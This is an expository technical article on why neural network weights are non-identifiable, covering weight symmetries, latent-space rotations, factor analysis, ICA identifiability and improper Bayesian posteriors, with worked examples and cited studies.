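# Non-identifiable representations in neural networks and the posterior over network weights

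## What does it mean for a network's weights to be non-identifiable?

An artificial neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Often, two different settings of the weights give the same output for every possible input, so no set of examples, however large, can favour one setting over the other. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) compare this to a similar problem in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups whose numbering is arbitrary.

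Someone who only wants good outputs can mostly ignore non-identifiability. It matters in practice for Bayesian methods, which put a probability distribution over the weights to try to estimate how far to trust a network's predictions.

### From prior to prediction

The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data D if the weights were w. The prior, p(w), is a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before seeing the data. The usual pick is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight, which amounts to the familiar training penalty on large weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

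p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the integral of likelihood times prior over all possible weights. If that integral is infinite, the posterior is improper, meaning that it cannot be normalized into a probability distribution.

For a new input x, the posterior predictive is the distribution of the output y, averaged over the posterior on the weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

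This integral usually has no closed form, so in practice researchers draw weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions, as Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) do in *Connecting the Dots*.

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function they compute. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function therefore have the same likelihood on every dataset, and their posterior probabilities differ only if their prior probabilities do.

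### A network with two weights

Formally, a parameter is identifiable if two different values of it always give different distributions of data. The smallest network that fails this test has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = w₁w₂x

The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 6) predict y = 6 at x = 1 and y = 12 at x = 2. If the observed values are 6.2 and 11.9, the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares sum to 0.05. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) make the same predictions, so they also have a squared error of 0.05. All three will have equal errors on any other data too, because they all compute the function 6x. The weights (2, 4) compute 8x and have a squared error of 20.05 on the same two observations, so data can easily rule them out.

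If we plot w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, the settings with w₁w₂ = 6 form a hyperbola. One branch lies in the upper right and passes through (1, 6), (2, 3) and (6, 1). The other lies in the lower left and passes through (−2, −3). As we move outward along either branch, one weight grows in magnitude without limit and the other shrinks towards zero, but the function stays the same.

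The transformation that carries one point of the hyperbola to another is

(w₁, w₂) → (c·w₁, w₂/c), for any c other than zero.

With c = 1/2 it takes (2, 3) to (1, 6), and with c = −1 it takes (2, 3) to (−2, −3). A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the function unchanged, and the orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that the symmetries can turn it into. Here the orbit is the whole hyperbola. Every other non-zero slope has its own hyperbola.

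Function space is the set of input-output functions, and all the weights in an orbit correspond to a single point in it. For this network, function space is the line of possible slopes. The slope w₁w₂ is identifiable, but the separate weights are not. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the general rule that we can identify, at most, the class of all weights that give the same input-output mapping.

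Slope zero is an exception. The settings that compute f(x) = 0 make up both axes of the graph, and no choice of c turns (0, 5) into (5, 0). So the set of weights that compute a given function, which mathematicians call its fiber, can be larger than any one orbit.

A prior can favor one weight setting over another when both have the same likelihood. Under independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the density falls with the sum of squared weights, which is 13 at (2, 3) and 37 at (1, 6). The posterior density is therefore e¹², or about 160,000, times higher at (2, 3), entirely because of the prior. The points (2, 3) and (−2, −3) still have equal posterior density. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies this network with any number of hidden units, where the Gaussian prior also breaks the rescaling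 symmetry and preserves the sign flip.

### The main exact symmetries

Larger networks have more ways to compute the same function with different weights. Two adjacent layers compute W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ is the matrix leading into h hidden units, σ is the activation function applied to each unit, and W₂ is the matrix leading out. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the transformations that leave this expression unchanged, and four of them are the most important.

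| Symmetry | Where it holds | Formula | Freedom with h hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting hidden units | All units share one activation function | W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), P a permutation matrix | h! orderings |
| Flipping signs | tanh units | −tanh(−z) = tanh(z) | 2ʰ sign patterns |
| Rescaling | ReLU units, which output max(0, z) | (1/c)·max(0, cz) = max(0, z), c > 0 | h positive numbers |
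| Invertible linear map | No activation between the layers | (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x, A an invertible matrix | h² numbers |

In each case, a change to the weights leaving a unit compensates for a change to the weights entering it. The two-weight network is the bottom row with h = 1, where the matrix A is the single number c. If A is a rotation matrix, it rotates the hidden vector, and the next layer reverses the rotation.

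In a deep network, the symmetries of each pair of adjacent layers are also symmetries of the whole network. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have similar symmetries. An attention head uses its "query" and "key" vectors only through their inner products, so a matching change to the key weights can cancel the effect of multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix. If the vectors have 64 entries, this matrix has 64² = 4,096 entries that can vary without changing the head's output.

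Permutations and sign flips are discrete symmetries, so they produce separate copies of a solution in weight space. Two tanh units give 2! × 2² = 8 copies. For a single hidden layer of 128 tanh units, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives a count of at least 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴. The standard Gaussian prior has the same value at every copy, so the posterior has a peak of the same height at each one.

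Rescalings and linear maps are continuous symmetries. Their orbits contain connected curves or surfaces, such as the branches of the hyperbola, along which the likelihood is constant.

### Redundancy from other causes

An exact symmetry applies at every setting of the weights, but a network with more units than its function needs has extra freedom at particular settings. Suppose a function needs one hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 6, and the network has two. If both units compute the same thing, their outgoing weights can be any two numbers that add up to 6. If instead the first unit has an outgoing weight of 6 and the second has an outgoing weight of zero, the second unit's incoming weights can be anything.

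Extra hidden units can connect solutions that would otherwise be isolated. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, start from the narrowest network that fits the data perfectly, whose solutions are isolated points that are permutations of one another. Three hidden units in one layer would give 3! = 6 such points. Adding one unit per layer is enough to join all the points into a single connected set. When the extra unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change to match those of any other unit without affecting the output. The other unit's outgoing weight can then be shifted to the extra unit, which leaves the other unit spare. Repeating these steps rearranges the whole layer while the function stays the same throughout.

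For certain activation functions, symmetries and surplus units account for all the redundancy in a network's weights. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for these functions, the weights are identifiable up to permutation exactly when they do not reduce to a smaller subnetwork. ReLU networks can have other kinds of redundancy.

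*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some region of weight space with nonzero volume is identifiable up to permuting and rescaling hidden units. In that region, the number of independent directions in function space is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, so it has seven such directions. The paper also constructs regions where no hidden unit can be removed, yet the weights can change continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function.

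Weights can be non-identifiable partly because of how layers combine. Each first-layer ReLU unit switches on or off across a line in input space (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), which normally puts a crease in the network's function. If every second-layer unit is inactive along that line, the crease does not appear in the output. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) attribute the remaining freedom in the first layer's weights to these hidden creases. They also built networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

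A shortage of data also leaves weights undetermined, but collecting more data fixes this. If we fit the line ax + b to a single noiseless observation, y = 12 at x = 2, both 6x and 5x + 2 pass through it. They predict 60 and 52 at x = 10, so a second observation will decide between them. Papamarkou and colleagues also count a shortage of data as a source of non-identifiability, and say that identifiability requires more data points than parameters. Under the formal definition, however, the line is identifiable even with one observation. By contrast, no further observation can distinguish (1, 6) from (2, 3) in the two-weight network.

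### Uncertainty about weights and about predictions

Researchers commonly divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, which remains even for someone who knows the right model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and in principle more data reduces it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division is a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. For a network that outputs the mean of y, the variance of a prediction splits accordingly:

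Var(y | x, D) = average over the posterior of Var(y | x, w) + variance over the posterior of f(x; w)

The first term is the aleatoric variance and the second is the epistemic variance. In the two-weight network, suppose the posterior puts half its probability on (2, 3) and half on (2, 4). At x = 10 the two predictions are 60 and 80, so the epistemic variance is 100. If the posterior is instead split equally between (2, 3) and (1, 6), both predictions are 60, so the epistemic variance is zero even though both weights are uncertain.

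Researchers disagree about whether to call the leftover spread in the weights "epistemic". Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, warn against using the entropy of the weights as a stand-in for the predictive uncertainty that more data would remove, because the mapping from weights to predictions typically has no inverse. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, instead proposes a measure that includes the spread of the weights, arguing that predictive variance alone misses it.

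There are four common ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through weight space that, if run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits one Gaussian at a peak of the posterior and sets its width from the curvature there. A deep ensemble trains several networks, often five, from different random initial weights and uses their disagreement as the estimate. All four methods work with settings of the weights, although most users want to know about the outputs.

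A posterior can leave the weights uncertain while fully determining the predictions. Rügamer describes a posterior that, with unlimited data, has shrunk to equal spikes at every reordering of the same hidden units. The weights have non-zero variance because the units differ and any of them may sit in any position, but the predictive variance is exactly zero at every input. Wiese and colleagues show that, for networks with finitely many such copies, one representative of each set of equivalent copies is enough to recover the full posterior predictive. In experiments with small classifiers, Papamarkou and colleagues obtained highly accurate predictive distributions from MCMC runs that had failed to converge on the weights.

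So data can determine a network's predictions without determining its weights. Unlimited data from the line 6x would determine that the output at x = 10 is 60, but w₁ could still be any number except zero.

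## Why can a learned latent space be rotated without changing the loss?

In the two-weight network, the first weight can grow by any factor as long as the second shrinks by the same factor. Wider networks allow the same trade with a matrix in place of the factor. Split a network into an encoder g, which turns an input x into a vector z = g(x) of d numbers, and a linear head, a matrix W that turns this vector into the output Wz. The vector z is the latent, or representation, of x, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors. For any invertible d × d matrix A,

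(WA⁻¹)(A g(x)) = W g(x)

A network with encoder Ag and head WA⁻¹ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, so it has the same loss on every dataset. If the encoder ends in a linear layer with weights V and biases b, we get Ag by replacing V with AV and b with Ab. The earlier layers can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and their weights don't change.

A rotation is the special case where A is an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning QᵀQ is the identity. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles. From here on, "rotation" also includes reflections, which are orthogonal too.

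Suppose an encoder has a single linear layer V, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the head is W = (2, −1). The input (2, 1) has latent (3, 1) and output 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The input (−2, 2) has latent (0, 2) and output −2. Rotating the latent space by 90 degrees takes any vector (a, b) to (−b, a), so the latents become (−1, 3) and (−2, 0). Rotating the head by the same 90 degrees gives WQ⁻¹ = (1, 2). The outputs are still 1·(−1) + 2·3 = 5 and 1·(−2) + 2·0 = −2.

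The rotation changes the first latent coordinate of the first input from 3 to −1 without changing the outputs, so the data can't support a claim about that coordinate alone. The distance between the two latents is √10 before and after. If we instead double the first coordinate of each latent and halve the first entry of the head, the outputs are still 5 and −2, but the distance rises to √37.

### Which matrices survive

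With a linear head and no penalty on the weights, every invertible A leaves the loss unchanged. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights and matches a Gaussian prior with equal variances, rules out most of these, because the squared entries of AV have the same sum as those of V for every V only if A is a rotation. In the example, the squared entries of V sum to 3 and those of W to 5, for a total of 8, and the 90-degree rotation changes neither sum. Doubling the first latent coordinate raises the total to 11, but stretching that coordinate by a factor of about 1.19 lowers the total to 7.66. Training with weight decay can therefore still stretch the latent space until the penalty stops falling, but it won't favor one rotation over another.

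The penalty has to cover both the encoder and the head. If it covers only the head, the head can shrink while the encoder grows to compensate, which makes the penalty as small as we like without changing the outputs.

Kobialka and colleagues work out which we. settings minimize the penalty when the two-weight network gets more hidden units. If the network has two hidden units and computes 6x, the penalty is smallest when the incoming weights are (√6 cos θ, √6 sin θ) and the outgoing weights are identical to them, for any angle θ. The squared weights sum to 12 at every angle, so the best settings form a circle. In general, rotations of a d-dimensional latent space have d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, compared with d² for all invertible matrices. For d = 64, that is 2,016 compared with 4,096.

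An activation function applied to each coordinate separately allows far fewer rotations. If a ReLU is placed between the latent and the head in the example, the original latents (3, 1) and (0, 2) pass through unchanged, but the rotated latents (−1, 3) and (−2, 0) become (0, 3) and (0, 0). No linear head can map (0, 0) to the required output of −2.

A change of basis A applied before a ReLU can be undone after it only if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B·ReLU(z) for every z. The right-hand side has creases only where some coordinate of z is zero. If a row of A mixed two coordinates, the left-hand side would have a crease along a slanted line, and the two sides couldn't match. Each row of A can therefore have only one non-zero entry, which must be positive because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. This leaves only permutations and positive rescalings of the coordinates,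 and weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry.

### Where the freedom sits in modern networks

Many modern architectures multiply two learned matrices with nothing in between, and the derivation above applies to each such product. The value and output matrices of an attention head determine what information it passes on. A low-rank adapter is a product of two thin matrices that fine-tuning adds to a fixed weight matrix. Zhao and colleagues derive the attention and adapter cases in the table below.

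| Place | Compensating changes | What leaves the function unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output and linear head | V → AV, W → WA⁻¹ | Any invertible A |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | W_Q → W_Q A⁻¹, W_K → W_K Aᵀ | Any invertible A |
| Values and outputs of an attention head | W_V → W_V A⁻¹, W_O → A W_O | Any invertible A |
| Low-rank adapter BC of rank r | B → BA⁻¹, C → AC | Any invertible r × r matrix A |
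| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Q times every matrix that writes to it, every matrix that reads from it times Q⁻¹ | Any rotation Q |

Each attention head has its own pair of matrices A, one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs. A layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 therefore has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 free numbers. Models with rotary position encodings rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position in the text before taking the inner product, so the query-key matrix A must commute with all of those rotations. In the standard version, this cuts the query-key free numbers for a 64-dimensional head from 4,096 to 64.

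The residual stream of a transformer is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Many language models apply RMSNorm before each read, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized one. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes the general case, in which an activation that rescales a vector by a function of its length permits any rotation. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the symmetry, but the gains can be merged into the matrices that read from the stream. Because all the layers share one stream, the same rotation Q has to apply from the input embedding to the final output.

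Some training objectives have no head, such as Zhao and colleagues' example of a self-supervised loss that depends on the latents only through their pairwise inner products, g(x)·g(x′). Applying the same rotation to every latent preserves these inner products, so the loss stays the same even though the network's output, which here is the latent itself, changes.

### The same freedom in factor analysis

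Statisticians knew this problem long before deep learning, from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved variables called factors. The model for a vector y of p measurements is

y = μ + LF + ε

F is a vector of q independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, L is the p × q matrix of loadings, and ε is Gaussian noise with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. The covariance of the data is LLᵀ + Ψ. Replacing L with LQ gives

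(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ + Ψ = LQQᵀLᵀ + Ψ = LLᵀ + Ψ

A Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so L and LQ give the same distribution of data. The same cancellation applies in probabilistic principal component analysis, the case where every measurement has the same noise variance, Ψ = σ²I. The columns of LQ span the same subspace for every Q, so the data can identify that subspace but not a set of axes within it.

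Suppose three verbal school tests each have factor loadings of (1, 0), and three mathematical ones each have loadings of (0, 1). We would read the two factors as verbal and mathematical ability. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the loadings into (0.71, −0.71) for the verbal tests and (0.71, 0.71) for the mathematical ones. The first factor then looks like general ability, and the second like a leaning towards mathematics. In both versions, the shared factors give a covariance of 1 between tests of the same kind and 0 between tests of different kinds, so we could not tell which reading is right, however many pupils took the tests.

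Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2022), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, point out that this rotational ambiguity does not affect predictions or the estimated covariance, but makes the usual posterior averages and intervals for the loadings meaningless. Under a prior that treats all rotations alike, the loading matrices L and −L have equal posterior density, so the posterior mean of every loading is zero. Sampling algorithms drift between rotations, so Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, align the samples before averaging them.

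The freedom is limited to rotations because the model fixes the factors' covariance at the identity. If that covariance were unknown, any invertible A could replace the rotation. Giving the factors unequal variances, which Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras suggest removes the rotational ambiguity, does so only in combination with a prior or constraint on the loadings themselves. Under the likelihood alone, the ambiguity remains because, if D is the diagonal matrix of factor variances, the loadings L D^(1/2) Q D^(−1/2) give the same data covariance as L for any rotation Q.

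Giving the factors a non-Gaussian distribution removes the freedom to rotate them. Two independent standard Gaussians form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees makes a diamond. The diamond's coordinates are dependent, because one can reach its largest value only when the other is zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to find the right axes. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof that the components are identifiable up to their order, sign and scale if at most one is Gaussian. The proof assumes noiseless data, as many independent components as measurements, and a linear, invertible mixing matrix.

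### When the freedom is at most linear

The derivation with A and A⁻¹ shows that some freedom always exists with a linear head. It doesn't rule out further freedom, such as two encoders whose latents are related by a curved transformation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that a broad class of models has no further freedom.

Their models assign each possible label y a vector w_y and a probability proportional to exp(w_y · g(x)). Ordinary classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the labels are the possible next tokens. So do models that pick out the true match for an input from a set of distractors, where a second network computes w_y. The theorem's two main assumptions are that the two models being compared give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and that in each model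 the differences between label vectors span the whole d-dimensional latent space, which requires at least d + 1 labels.

The proof takes a few lines. For two labels a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (w_a − w_b) · g(x), because the normalizing constant cancels. If the second model has label vectors w′ and encoder g′, then

(w′_a − w′_b) · g′(x) = (w_a − w_b) · g(x)

Choose d pairs of labels whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and put the differences into the columns of matrices M and M′. The d equations together are M′ᵀg′(x) = Mᵀg(x), so

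g′(x) = (M′ᵀ)⁻¹Mᵀ g(x)

The matrix in front of g(x) is the same for every input, so the two encoders differ by a single linear map.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens as labels and a latent dimension of 768, but many image classifiers have fewer labels than latent dimensions. With ten classes and a 512-dimensional latent, the differences between class vectors span at most nine dimensions. The component of the latent in the other 503 dimensions can be any function of the input, including a highly nonlinear one, without affecting the probabilities.

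Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. Two small classifiers with two-dimensional latents and 18 classes, trained from different random weights, had latents that were almost perfectly linearly related after about 4,000 training steps. For self-supervised networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, similarity rose with the amount of data and with width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. Across the four released sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last-layer representations, which the theorem covers, were much more strongly correlated between models than those of three earlier layers.

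The requirement of exactly equal probabilities matters. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have almost identical output distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having linearly related latents. Their construction can be illustrated with four classes in two dimensions. In one model, the latents of cats lie to the north, dogs to the east, ships to the south and trucks to the west. In the other, dogs and ships trade places. If each class vector is long and points at its own cluster, both models put nearly all the probability on the correct class, so their outputs are almost identical. But cats are opposite ships in the first model and opposite dogs in the second. A linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points, so it cannot turn one arrangement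 into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also found that some real CIFAR-10 classifiers had quite different representations despite performing similarly well.

This is a serious limit in practice, because a trained classifier is usually confident and never exactly optimal. The tiny probabilities it gives to wrong labels contain the information about how classes are arranged, but they have little effect on the loss. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models, based on the variation in log-probability ratios, and show that models close under this distance must have similar latents. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

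Representations in earlier layers reach the output through a nonlinear function, so the theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't apply to them. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker result for this case. They assume that the data determine the network's output and that the layers after the latent nearly preserve distances, stretching or shrinking them locally by a factor of at most 1 + L. Distances between latents must then roughly match distances between outputs, which are the same in every training run. So the latents of two runs agree up to a rotation and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). When L is small, cutting the error tenfold requires making L about a hundred times smaller. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance condition is hard to test in real networks.

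### When even a linear map is too much to hope for

With an unrestricted nonlinear head, any invertible function h can replace the matrix A. The encoder h(g(x)) followed by the head W(h⁻¹(z)) gives the original output, so h can bend the latent space as well as rotate it without changing the loss. Requiring the latent coordinates to be statistically independent, as in linear ICA, does not rule this out.

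Nonlinear ICA tests that idea. It assumes that the observations are x = f(s), where the sources s are independent and the unknown function f is smooth and invertible but otherwise arbitrary. There are as many sources as observed variables, and each data point is an independent draw from the same distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and in a journal paper the following year, that this problem always has infinitely many solutions.

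The argument builds on a construction from the early 1950s by the mathematician Georges Darmois. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. We can take height as the first source and each person's weight percentile among people of the same height as the second. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the second source is independent of the first. Together, the two sources reproduce the data exactly. But we could equally start with weight and use the height percentile among people of the same weight. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that changing the order gives a different solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that we could even start with an arbitrary function of height and weight. Assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer helps, because we can reshape each source's distribution without making the sources dependent.

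*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes how to get infinitely many more solutions from any one solution by applying transformations that mix the sources but preserve their joint distribution. With two independent standard Gaussian sources, for example, we can rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, say 30 degrees at distance 1 and 90 degrees at distance 2. Each circle around the origin simply rotates, so the sources remain independent standard Gaussians, but no linear map relates the new sources to the originals. Variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data from latents with a standard Gaussian prior, commonly allow this kind of transformation as well as ordinary rotation.

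The theorem of Roeder and colleagues avoids the problem because its models have labels and a linear step between latent and log-probability. Its guarantee is also weaker than the one nonlinear ICA seeks. The theorem establishes what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, meaning that every training run gives the same representation, in this case up to a linear map. Nonlinear ICA aims to recover the variables that generated the data, which Nelson and colleagues call structural identifiability.

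Recovering the sources requires extra assumptions. One option is to restrict f severely. Hyvärinen and Pajunen identified two sources up to a rotation by assuming that f preserves angles. Another option is to use time. If each source depends on its own past but not on the other sources, the sources must be independent across every time lag, which gives many more constraints than independence at a single moment. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that sufficiently strong time dependence, together with sufficient non-Gaussianity, identifies the sources up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each. Pairs of related observations can help in a similar way, even when the sources are Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that one self-supervised method recovers such sources up to a rotation.

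## In what senses can the posterior over weights be ill-defined?

A posterior over weights can be ill-defined in several unrelated ways. Its total probability may be infinite, in which case it doesn't exist. If it does exist, the prior alone may determine its shape along each orbit. It may never shrink to a point, however much data we collect. And some training losses don't correspond to any likelihood, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply. A proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, fixes only the first problem.

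### Infinite total probability

Suppose we give the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x a flat prior, which has the same density at every pair (w₁, w₂). To normalize the posterior, we have to integrate the likelihood L(w₁w₂) over the whole plane. It helps to change variables to the slope β = w₁w₂ and the first weight t = w₁. At a fixed t, changing the slope by dβ changes w₂ by dβ/t, so dw₁ dw₂ = dt dβ/|t| and

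∫∫ L(w₁w₂) dw₁ dw₂ = ∫ L(β) dβ × ∫ dt/|t|

With Gaussian noise and at least one observation away from x = 0, the first integral is finite. The second is infinite because each tenfold range of t, such as 1 to 10 or 0.1 to 1, contributes ln 10 (about 2.3), and there are infinitely many such ranges toward both infinity and zero. More data narrows L(β) but doesn't affect the second integral, so no dataset can make this posterior proper.

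The integral diverges because rescaling can continue forever. Rotations eventually return to where they started, so they don't cause this problem. Consider the network f(x) = (w₁² + w₂²)x, where the weights that compute 6x form a circle of radius √6. In polar coordinates, with s for the slope, the normalizing integral is

∫∫ L(w₁² + w₂²) dw₁ dw₂ = π ∫ L(s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

The angle contributes only a finite factor of π, so a flat prior gives a proper posterior here, even though no data can determine the angle. The same is true of rotations in d dimensions, because the set of d × d rotation matrices has finite volume. But an encoder with a linear head also allows every invertible rescaling of the latent space, so a flat prior on both gives an improper posterior.

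Statisticians have proposed flat priors for neural networks. The weights of a hidden unit are hard to interpret, so it is hard to say in advance what values they should have. For this reason, Lee's *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* starts from a flat prior for networks with one hidden layer of logistic units, which output 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This prior gives an improper posterior for two reasons, neither of which requires an exact rescaling symmetry.

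The posterior over weights can be ill-defined for two reasons. First, a logistic unit with very large weights is almost a step function, and making the weights ten times larger barely changes it, so the likelihood levels off at a non-zero value over an infinite region. Second, two hidden units may have the same outputs on all the training data. The outgoing weight of one can then grow without limit while the other's falls by the same amount, leaving the likelihood unchanged.

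Lee's remedy is a flat prior restricted to weights below a large bound, such as 100,000, and to networks where the determinant of ZᵀZ exceeds a small number, such as 0.0001. Here Z is the matrix of hidden-unit outputs, with one row per data point, and the determinant is zero when the outputs of some units are linearly dependent. For fixed hidden weights, fitting the output weights is ordinary linear regression, so the integral over them is finite when the units' outputs are linearly independent. The remaining integral, over the hidden weights, covers a bounded region. The argument also requires the network's error on the data to stay above some minimum, because an exact fit would let the estimated noise variance fall to zero and the likelihood grow without limit.

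This worked well for prediction. On simulated data about the position of a robot arm, Lee's network had a mean squared test error of 0.00501, where the best possible was 0.005. Lee notes that the bounds exclude only functions that are numerically indistinguishable from ones they allow.

The bounds matter much more for statements about weights. Suppose we know that the slope of the two-weight network is 6, and we limit each weight's magnitude to D. The average magnitude of w₁ is then about D/ln(D²/6), which is about 4,700 when D is 100,000 and 38,700 when D is a million, although the network computes 6x in both cases.

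The prior alone can also make the posterior improper, without any symmetry. Dropout multiplies a layer's inputs by random noise during training. In 2015, Kingma, Salimans and Welling reinterpreted a version with Gaussian noise as variational inference under a log-uniform prior, whose density for each weight is C/|w| for some constant C. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) proved in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* that the resulting posterior is generally improper. If the likelihood is continuous and positive at w = 0, it stays above some r > 0 in a neighborhood of zero. The normalizing integral is then at least r times the integral of C/|w| over that neighborhood, which is infinite. Standard networks with ReLU or sigmoid units meet this condition.

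Cutting off the prior near zero and at large values makes it proper, but the answer then depends on the cut-offs. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, work through a logistic regression with one weight, where the probability of y = 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ) and the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. They show that as the cut-offs widen, the posterior mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how quickly each one moves. Their formulas give these values for three choices, together with the predicted probability of y = 1 at x = 1:

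| Allowed range of the weight's magnitude | Posterior mean of w | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10³ | 72 | 0.73 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ | 36,000 | 0.74 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10³ | 4.2 | 0.51 |

The last row shows that predictions can suffer too. This weight is identifiable, so a change in its distribution changes the output.

Variational dropout nonetheless performs well in practice. Hron and colleagues explain that its objective leaves out the infinite normalizing constant but includes a penalty that rises with the ratio of each weight's squared mean to its variance. The method is therefore a form of penalized maximum likelihood, and its uncertainty estimates don't have their usual Bayesian meaning.

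A proper prior rules out all these failures as long as the likelihood is bounded. The normalizing constant p(D) is the average of the likelihood over the prior (*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, 2025), so it can't exceed the likelihood's upper bound. In classification the likelihood is a product of probabilities, so it is at most 1. In regression it is bounded if the noise variance is fixed. If we also estimate the noise variance and the network can fit the data exactly, the prior has to make variances near zero unlikely enough to keep p(D) finite.

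With standard Gaussian priors on both weights, the divergent integral for the two-weight network becomes

∫ exp(−(t² + β²/t²)/2) dt/|t|

The integral is finite for every non-zero slope. The t² term suppresses large values of t, and the β²/t² term suppresses values near zero. If w₁ has a Gaussian prior and w₂ a flat one, the β²/t² term disappears and the integral diverges at t = 0.

*Priors for Neural Networks* (Lee, 2003) states that a Gaussian prior on the hidden weights and a flat prior on the output weights give a proper posterior for logistic networks. With a single input, however, the posterior is improper for the same reason as in the two-weight network. A hidden unit whose input weight is close to zero has an almost constant output, so its output weight can be very large as long as the output bias cancels the constant part. A Gaussian prior on every weight avoids this problem.

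### The prior decides the position on the orbit

A proper posterior can still contain nothing that the data say about where the weights lie on an orbit. In the two-weight network, the slope β determines the function, and t determines the position on its hyperbola. We can factor the prior as p(β) p(t | β). The likelihood depends only on β, so

p(β, t | D) ∝ L(β) p(β) × p(t | β)

Conditioning on the slope removes everything except the last factor:

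p(t | β, D) = p(t | β)

Once we know the function, the posterior and the prior on its orbit are the same. The argument applies to any network if β stands for the function and t for the position among the weights that compute it.

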